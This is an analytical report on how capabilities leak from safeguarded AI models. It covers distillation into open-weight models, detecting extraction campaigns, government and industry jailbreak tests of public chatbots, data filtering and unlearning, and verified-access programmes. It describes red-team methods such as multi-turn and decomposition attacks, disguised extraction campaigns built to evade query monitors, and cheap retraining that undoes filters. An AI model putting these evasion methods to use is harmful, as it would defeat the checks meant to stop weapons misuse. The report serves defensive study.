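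Without laboratory work or a trial with novices, the study shows only that the written answers improved, so it can't establish uplift.

### Stronger open-weight models

The open-weight models in the study date from 2024, and developers have since released much better ones. This could make the transfer matter less, because a misuser doesn't need the safeguarded model's answers if an open-weight model can already do the restricted task. Reflection AI's Beam, for instance, scores well above the median specialist on a test of laboratory knowledge, and anyone can retrain it.

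But a better open-weight model also starts closer to any dangerous level of ability. Suppose answers become dangerous at a score of 5.0, and training always recovers 40% of the gap.

| Situation (invented scores) | Open model alone | Safeguarded model | Open model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models are weak | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Both models have improved | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| The open model is already dangerous | 5.5 | 7.0 | 6.1 |

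The transfer matters most in the second row, where the frontier model is so far past the threshold that training on its answers takes the open-weight model past it too. Kaunismaa and colleagues warn about this case. In the first row, the open-weight model is still too weak to be dangerous after the transfer. In the third, it would be past the threshold even if the safeguarded model's developer stopped the transfer completely.

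On balance, better open-weight models probably make transfer more concerning where safeguarded models keep a clear lead. Where that lead disappears, transfer matters less, but only because the open-weight models are already about as capable, which is a more direct problem. The share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) for a 2026 pair of models could be higher or lower than in the study. Larger models recovered more of the gap in 2024, but a newer open-weight model may already have learned much of what permitted answers can teach.

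A recent cybersecurity case shows why developers take the possibility seriously. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, says more cautiously that Zhipu attempted to distil capabilities from Claude, and notes that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Neither report estimates how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from other companies' models. The case also concerns distillation in general, so it isn't evidence that answers in neighbouring domains were enough to transfer the capabilities.

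### Detecting large-scale extraction

A developer that can't tell from a single answer whether someone will train on it can still look for people collecting answers in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000).

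Anthropic acknowledges that a single prompt from such a campaign may look benign, so it looks for huge volumes of prompts concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that is especially valuable for training. Much of the evidence for who was responsible came from outside the prompts, including network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and reports from other companies. Anthropic now uses classifiers to detect suspicious traffic and other tools to spot coordinated accounts. It also applies stricter verification to the types of account most often abused, and shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers.

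In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times reports that this figure is based on the number of reasoning tokens extracted, meaning the working that a model writes out before its answer. Anthropic also claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Tribune adds that the defences include a two-stage classifier, limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, usage caps, and charges for blocked queries.

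These are the company's own figures, and they include only the extraction it recognises. More importantly for adjacent domains, the defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which companies copying the model value more than its final answers, whereas Kaunismaa and colleagues trained on answers. A 99% fall in extracted reasoning could leave the number of ordinary chemistry answers that someone could collect almost or entirely unchanged. The Kaunismaa experiment also used far less data than the smallest of the three campaigns, so it would have lacked the volume that makes those campaigns easy to notice.

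Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, examined how much a provider could detect from the queries alone, with no other way to connect the accounts. Khilar added simulated campaigns to real chatbot traffic and tested the final detectors on 17 weeks of data not used to design them. Simple campaigns spread over many accounts could be detected in 86% to 100% of weeks, while monitors that judged each account separately missed them. The best detector also caught disguised campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks.

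Campaigns disguised well enough to escape every detector transferred at most 42% as much capability to a small student model as an easily detected campaign did. This is encouraging for defenders, but the test used a small model and ordinary skills such as mathematics, so the reduction might be different for restricted chemistry.

Khilar attributes the limits to the fact that honest users coordinate too. Students ask about the same homework, and companies run the same test questions from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of honest users that week. A customer evaluating a model can look exactly like someone copying it, and a campaign that forwards real users' requests may be undetectable from the queries alone. This is the problem of matched benign requests, applied to groups of accounts.

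The study found no usable detector when colluding accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total. On a service with a million active accounts, that would be 25,000, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to all three companies together. Query monitoring at that scale would need to be combined with other evidence, such as the payment and network records Anthropic used.

### Defences beyond the source model

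Kaunismaa and colleagues propose measures for the developers of both models. The developer of the safeguarded model could vet customers before giving them access to advanced scientific capabilities. The developer of an open-weight model could test, before release, how dangerous the model becomes after training on a frontier model's answers. The researchers consider neither measure perfect.

The release test has to allow for source models that don't exist yet. The same Llama 3.3 70B model recovered 38.8% of the gap with one source model and 71.1% with a later one. A developer could add a safety margin for future improvement, but couldn't recall the weights if the margin was too small. Repeating the test after each major frontier release would at least show other people how the risk had changed.

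In their slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues also raise two ideas for further research, removing hazardous knowledge from open-weight models and replacing it with false facts. To work, either change would have to persist through the same training on permitted answers that the study used. False facts could also mislead honest users if they affected the model's answers on neighbouring subjects.

Researchers are also developing ways to show that one model learned from another. *Watermark Basins* (2026) presents a method for detecting distillation in a suspect model without access to its weights, and describes this as a complement to monitoring queries. Proof of copying could support a legal claim or a decision to cut off a customer. But investigators can obtain it only after the second model exists, and only if they have access to that model. They cannot examine an open-weight model that someone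 trains and keeps on their own computer.

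## Tests of deployed chatbots and what they show

Government investigators, security companies and research institutes have also tested public chatbots by posing as people who want harmful help. To isolate adjacent-domain leakage, testers would have to make only honest, permitted requests and compare what the answers let someone do with what a search engine would. None of the best-known tests meets these conditions. Most let testers use any method that worked, so their results mix leakage with ordinary jailbreaks.

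### GAO's covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, how someone could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or the economy. In spring 2026, GAO staff tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, presents the results.

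The investigators chose two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm, and randomly assigned two platforms to each (MeriTalk, 2026). The platforms are labelled A to D in the published findings, so readers can't tell which company's chatbot produced which result. GAO also withheld the prompts.

Safeguards on all four platforms reacted to the requests, for example by refusing them or removing information. The investigators got past them each time and, in less than 12 hours per platform, obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether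 the removals were safety measures or errors.

GAO checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. It also found mistakes, including inaccurate maps. Staff changed some checks for safety reasons and didn't test every instruction. GAO therefore assessed whether the information could help with planning, and it doesn't claim that an attack would have succeeded.

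### How much came from permitted answers

GAO's tests show that safeguards failed, but they don't isolate one kind of failure. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that the investigators used several methods. Some were ordinary jailbreaks, but another used small, harmless-looking steps and was closer to decomposition. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how much each method contributed.

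FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one unnamed company responded to GAO's tests by classifying more than 300 of the prompts. It found that about a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals, and a third to replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. GAO's Kevin Walsh pointed out that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

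OpenAI reviewed 325 responses, according to IBTimes UK, and FedScoop reports that the company judged that three responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, more than 99% complied, yet GAO concluded that ChatGPT had provided information usable in an attack.

The three responses may have contained nearly everything that mattered, which would make this mainly a jailbreak. Alternatively, the permitted responses may have supplied much of the plan, which would be serious leakage. The investigators may also have filled the gaps themselves, since MeriTalk reports that they drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI complained that GAO hadn't consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from these other sources. Someone with the transcripts could test these explanations by removing the three responses and asking experts how much of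 the plan was left.

### Limits and replies

Anthropic objected that GAO hadn't measured uplift because it had no comparison group working without a chatbot. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. This gap is significant because the time saved is the main uplift GAO claims. GAO says that the information wasn't new and that the platforms' contribution was to assemble it "within hours, rather than weeks or months", but nobody timed the same work with an ordinary search engine.

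GAO also accepts that one test per platform was too few for statistical significance. If a determined tester succeeded only half the time, four successes in four tests would still happen 6.25% of the time (0.5⁴). The results show that someone could get past each platform's safeguards, but not how often an attempt would work. They also don't show which platform was safest, because the scenarios differed between platforms.

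The tests are also out of date. Homeland Security News Wire lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and all four companies say their products have improved since. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, added that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company treats as lower risk than free or foreign ones. GAO might therefore have encountered stricter safeguards with other accounts.

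OpenAI replayed the requests behind the 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra. The newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and it refused the requests that had produced the three problem responses. GAO didn't independently verify this. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the replay probably overstates the improvement, because the requests were written for an older model and an investigator who met a new refusal would have tried something else. A fairer test would let GAO's staff start again with Astra and adapt their requests to its responses.

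In its letter, Anthropic doesn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). The company said it couldn't verify GAO's findings.

### Cisco's test of persistence

Cisco, a networking and security company, tested whether models that refuse at first keep refusing when an attacker persists. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 adversarial prompts and gave one response to each. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, and there were 6,986 attacks across all the models.

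The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against eight of the configurations tested.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 3.64% | 16.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
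| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Multi-turn attacks succeeded between about 8% and 88% of the time across all 15 models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were almost equally resistant to single-turn attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks against Grok.

However, the difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone. All three Amazon models did better in the multi-turn test, but extra turns shouldn't make an attacker less successful, because the attacker can always begin with the prompt that works best in a single turn. The two tests therefore probably differ in other ways, such as which harmful requests they contain.

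Decomposition was one of five strategies in the multi-turn test. Averaged over the models, success rates for the strategies ranged from about 20% to 30%, and decomposition was neither the highest nor the lowest. The decomposition test is the part of the study closest to adjacent-domain leakage, but it doesn't isolate that leakage, because Conley and Chang recorded whether the attacker reached a goal and didn't require each request along the way to be allowed by the developer's policy.

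The attack success rates of 8% to 88% in Cisco's study come from tests covering a wide mixture of content, including profanity, hate speech and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. In categories with at least 50 attacks, average success ranged from 3.70% to 61.33%. An article in The Next Web gives the 8% to 88% range in an account of how Cisco's researchers got chatbots to discuss biological weapons, so readers could easily mistake it for the success rate for questions about those weapons.

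The results may not hold for public chatbots, because Conley and Chang tested the models without the content filters and other protections that a company may add to its product. They also deliberately included prompts that had worked well in the past, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users get harmful answers. Cisco, which sells protection that runs outside the model, concludes that customers need it. That conclusion is still reasonable, since no model in the study resisted every attack.

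### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its specialists need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in this time between models for some kinds of malicious request. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. His team eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

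The most recent published figure is similar to the seven-hour result. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The similarity doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the tests used different models and possibly different kinds of request.

The time needed for a jailbreak also depends heavily on the subject. For one model, Davies says a jailbreak took about 5 hours for a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The company had evidently put most of its effort into the first category. A safeguard can therefore be strong for the core of a restricted subject and weak for requests close to it. The other requests were still harmful, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about legitimate neighbouring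 subjects.

More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak. In the institute's data, scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvements to companies' work on their safeguards. He also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

An independent test in July 2026 found similarly large differences between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of jailbreaking a model reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking under the test's conditions, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300.

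Like other jailbreak results, these times and costs are weak evidence about leakage, because a company could extend the time needed for a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours without changing any permitted answer.

### Whether text becomes ability

Like the refusal benchmarks, these tests mostly judge what a model writes. Models can write accurate instructions, but a person may still be unable to carry them out. The AI Security Institute reports that models have produced laboratory protocols that proved feasible in practice, and that the best models outperform human experts at troubleshooting experiments. According to The Next Web, experts who reviewed some of ChatGPT users' conversations about poisons and biological weapons judged the information "dangerously accurate".

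The best evidence comes from a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They divided 153 novices into a group that could use language models and a group that had only the internet, then asked them to do laboratory tasks related to dual-use biology. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

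These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The trial found no evidence that the models helped novices finish, but so few people finished that it couldn't have reliably detected a moderate effect. Even if twice as many people had finished with language models as without them (ten against five), the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant on an ordinary test.

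Individual tasks provide more information, because more people completed at least one. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The evidence for this modest benefit is weak, because the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with a reduction of about a quarter, no effect, or more than a doubling.

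A modest benefit on each task could matter over a sequence. If a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, a 1.4-fold uplift would raise that chance to 70%, and the chance of completing all three would rise from 12.5% to 34.3%. The same arithmetic makes partial blocking look effective over many steps. The trial's completion rates showed no gain of this kind, perhaps because real tasks aren't independent and a novice who struggles with one may also struggle with the next.

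The result suggests that a good written answer doesn't necessarily make a novice competent, which fits OpenAI's hypothesis that practical laboratory skill is the main obstacle. It doesn't show that leakage from neighbouring domains is harmless, because the trial compared people with and without a model and didn't separate the effects of permitted and restricted answers. The trial also tested novices, whereas a trained scientist might already have the skill and need only one missing piece of information.

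The trial used models from mid-2025, more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra. Newer models are more capable and may be better at explaining why an experiment failed, but newer safeguards may refuse more of the questions a novice would ask. The 2025 result can't show which effect is larger.

Researchers don't appear to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The February 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which Hindustan Times describes, also studied novices, but on computer-based biology tasks. Reflection AI's small trial used newer models but graded only written plans. Neither study can establish whether current models help novices succeed in the laboratory.

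Some scientists quoted by Ynetnews caution that chatbots alone don't make biological weapons easy to produce, because the work requires specialised knowledge.

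## Safeguards that do not depend on reading the request

Refusals, classifiers and monitors all depend on what a user asks or what a model answers, so an innocent-looking question about a neighbouring subject gives them little to detect. A developer can also limit what the model knows or who may use all of its abilities, and neither approach requires noticing anything suspicious in a request. Both still require the developer to decide what to restrict, which is hard because neighbouring domains share knowledge.

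### Removing knowledge before or after training

Developers can filter the pretraining data, dropping selected documents before the model learns from them. They can also use unlearning, which alters a trained model to try to stop it from producing the unwanted knowledge.

Removing knowledge from a trained model has proved difficult. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes existing unlearning methods as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and hard to evaluate. Anyone with the model's weights could usually restore the suppressed knowledge with a few hundred steps of further training, probably because these methods, like refusal training, mostly change whether the model uses its knowledge and leave the knowledge in place.

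O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with or without text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged documents that used at least two sensitive terms. The strong filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of all documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them.

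The team measured the loss with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to biological threats. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%. The team therefore separated out 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone.

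| Questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| Guessable from the options | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| The rest | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

Random guessing would score 25%. On the last row, the unfiltered model beat that by about 18 points and the filtered models by about 9 or 10, so filtering removed roughly half of the measurable knowledge. In a harder version of the test, where the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

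The unfiltered model scored only 36.34% on that harder version, so it had little knowledge to lose. A Llama model of similar size scored 64.63% on the questions in the last row. The experiment shows that filtering works on small, lightly trained models, but a frontier model might infer much more from the data that remains after filtering.

### What filtering did to neighbouring subjects

The weak filter lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 45.70% to 44.74%, while two commonsense scores rose slightly. O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent loss outside biology. They also tested harmless biology with school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap with the hazardous-knowledge test. That makes sense for a test of harmless knowledge, but it doesn't measure the loss to the honest users who are probably affected most, such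 as medical students learning about viruses.

The keyword list also flagged a lot of harmless text. On two sets of labelled documents, it caught about 98% of what the team wanted to remove, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged needed removing. The classifier in the weak filter reduces this over-flagging. Running it on the whole training set would have added less than 1% to the computing used for training, so the extra computing doesn't explain why a developer would use keywords alone.

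The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as using toxic language doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If OpenAI is right that a lack of practical laboratory skill is a novice's main obstacle in biology, filtering may have trouble keeping a model from learning what novices most need help with, because it can learn to troubleshoot experiments from ordinary scientific documents.

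### Whether the loss survives retraining

The clearest advantage of filtering is that it holds up under retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text across 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best earlier methods.

The comparison included circuit breaking, which alters a trained model to scramble its internal processing of a restricted subject. Before any retraining, it suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. But further training on harmless text, similar to what a company might do to adapt a model, quickly undid the suppression, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

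The team also tried adding documents full of false biology, an idea that Kaunismaa and colleagues later raised for protecting open-weight models. This had no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often increased the hazardous-knowledge scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at guessing.

A newer study is less encouraging about durability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. These models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do.

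In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for other proteins. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on viral proteins improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it, while accuracy on non-viral proteins improved 99% as much. The exact percentages are uncertain because most of the viral loss came from a single family of viruses and the team trained each model only once.

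Retraining on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Neither figure includes the cost of finding suitable data, which O'Brien and colleagues consider the bigger obstacle. They note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. For protein models that obstacle barely exists, because most of the relevant data is public.

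### Removing too little or too much

If the restaurant removes only the pages with the house recipe, the assistant still knows a great deal about brown sauces and may be able to work the recipe out. Removing every page about sauces would leave it unable to help anyone make gravy. A filter also applies to every user, so the restaurant can't keep a page for a professional cook and remove it for a rival.

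Maiwald and colleagues found signs of the first problem when they gave their largest filtered model further training on measured mutations in non-viral proteins only. The training closed 63% of the model's gap with the original unfiltered model on viral proteins in one test and 33% in another. An unfiltered model given the same training stayed well ahead in the first test, so the permitted data didn't replace everything the filter had removed. But the data still helped with the restricted subject, as permitted chemistry answers did in the transfer experiment.

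Widening the filter for a mid-sized protein model to remove 42 times as many sequences (4.8% of the total instead of 0.11%) made the effect on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as large. The wider filter did little damage elsewhere, but biologists can separate viral from non-viral proteins fairly cleanly. Chemistry has no such clean division, because legitimate and restricted work use many of the same techniques. Even with the protein models, a vaccine researcher would lose useful predictions about viruses.

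*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the developer cares more about what a user receives than about what the model knows. It still recommends filtering as the safer option as long as protections added after training remain weak.

Researchers are also looking for ways to keep the knowledge in a model but control access to it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to give hazardous answers only when the developer's server adds a special marker, and to refuse otherwise. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that concentrates dual-use knowledge in a small set of parameters that the developer can remove. The developer can then offer the complete model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else. The marker protects only models that the developer hosts, whereas a developer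 could also publish the reduced model's weights.

### Documents that the user supplies

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when a document supplies it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the relevant abstract came with the question. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied documents.

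O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document may not need the model. That is a good argument when the document states the answer plainly, but it is weaker when the reader needs help understanding or applying the document, which a capable model could provide.

This weakness can be useful when the developer hosts the model. The developer could filter the model for everyone and connect a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users, but it would need a way to decide whom to trust.

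### What OpenAI unlocks, and for whom

Verified access combines strict defaults for the public with wider permissions for people the developer has vetted. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Blue is for defensive work and accepts organisations and individual adults. Red also covers authorised attacks on a client's systems, and only approved organisations can apply.

| Programme | Who can qualify | What it unlocks |
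|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals doing approved defensive work | Fewer refusals on several main models, for tasks such as analysing malware and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations with stronger checks | Fewer refusals on Astra, and specialised cyber models |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations with a suitable research purpose | OpenAI's main models for legitimate biology |
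| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations, and academic laboratories at US universities | OpenAI's most capable biology models |

OpenAI tested Astra with Daybreak Blue permissions before releasing it, but Blue users currently get Astra only with its standard safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on giving them the looser version. According to Fortune (2026), the first testers with Astra's full cyber abilities included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

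After approval, an administrator still has to enable the wider permissions, and on newer models the user must also select them for the request. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass the access on to their own clients.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply, plus a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. It also asks applicants to confirm they have a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting misuse.

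### One model under two levels of safeguards

Anthropic applied the same idea to Fable and Mythos, introduced in the first section. Anthropic (2026) published the system card for version 5.1 of both models on 1 September. In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws but not develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers security professionals three levels of wider access, covering Mythos 5.1 and two less restricted product lines, Opus and Sonnet. An earlier version of the programme's rules, which covered only Opus and Sonnet, let vetted users unlock dual-use work but did not let users apply to unlock activities with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware.

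Safeguards are stricter for biology. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* states that Fable models will continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, so most researchers in biology and chemistry have to use Opus models. Anthropic is setting up a separate programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, and has enrolled the first participants.

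The two-level release depends on the safeguards in Fable, the public version, because Fable has all of Mythos's capabilities. Anyone who gets around those safeguards can use capabilities meant only for vetted users. HLTH (2026) reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls after Amazon researchers described ways around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic improved its classifier, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

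### How far vetting reduces leakage

Verified access helps most where monitors are least effective, which is when honest users ask for exactly what a misuser needs. Suppose 80% of the honest requests for a piece of information come from verified users. If the developer refuses these requests from everyone else, it wrongly refuses 20% of the honest ones, and a misuser has to obtain a verified account to get an answer. A monitor that can't tell honest users from misusers would have to refuse everyone to provide the same protection.

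This only works if the public version blocks the neighbouring question. Anthropic's rule on professional biology does so across a wide area. A programme that only adds permissions for experts doesn't change the public answers or what they reveal in combination. The developer also can't verify everyone with a good reason to ask. The diner with coeliac disease, for example, has no professional credentials.

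Nobody outside the companies can judge how accurate the vetting is. OpenAI's pages on Daybreak and biology research give no figures for wrongly rejected applicants, wrongly approved ones or abuse by approved users. Anthropic does publish some figures on blocking. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but attributes part of the improvement to the decision to allow searches for flaws. A looser rule produces fewer wrongful blocks even if the classifier is no better at applying it.

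### Small laboratories and researchers abroad

An institution with a compliance office can easily name someone to oversee access and review insider risks, but a three-person laboratory may struggle to, even if its work is just as legitimate. Similarly, independent security researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Red.

Access can also depend on nationality and location. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate route for academic laboratories at US universities. Laboratories elsewhere need to go through an eligible organisation with a business agreement. A public-health team in a poorer country could therefore have a strong need for such a model but no practical way to qualify.

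The developers accept part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" but defends a conservative approach to dual-use work. OpenAI also widened access to GPT-Rosalind in June, opening it to eligible organisations worldwide, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use for projects such as disease surveillance, though they still need approval.

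In cybersecurity, OpenAI introduced automated identity checks so that individual defenders could qualify more easily. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and plans to expand the company's verification programme. The fund could help people who never get access, because repairs to the software benefit everyone who uses it.

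### Privacy and stolen accounts

Vetting requires users to reveal who they are, and the companies then want to monitor what they do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring. In security work, the stored records could expose a company's unpatched flaws. To address this, Anthropic plans to run the automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, some customers already exempt from retention can remain so. The system should reduce the data Anthropic holds, though monitoring will continue.

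Attackers also have reason to steal verified accounts. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to verify their identity and register a physical security key, and it disables password sign-in and email recovery. These measures make remote theft much harder, but they can't stop an approved user from helping someone else, which is why the biology programme also asks institutions to control insider risks.

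Credentials don't establish good intentions either. The people Anthropic blocked in September over possible weapons work included scientists, and a real affiliation may show that someone does biology but not what the work is for. Developers therefore still need to monitor users after approving them. Vetting also helps with monitoring, because an investigator who finds misuse has a named person and institution to contact.

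### Models without a gate

Open-weight models have no account to verify, and users can run them without outside monitoring. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months. If that still holds, restricting who can use a closed model's abilities delays access to them by about that long, unless the open model's developer has removed the relevant knowledge.

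Of the two approaches, only filtering still has an effect after someone downloads the weights. It protects best where the missing data is hard to obtain, and poorly where anyone can collect the data and retrain the model cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest also controlling access to the models or to the dual-use data.

The delay can still be valuable. In April, Anthropic gave an early Mythos model to a small group of organisations for defensive work, before it offered a comparable model to the public. Any software flaws they fix during that time stay fixed when an open model catches up, provided that people install the fixes. Biology has fewer quick fixes, because a new vaccine or surveillance system can take much longer than a year to develop and deploy.
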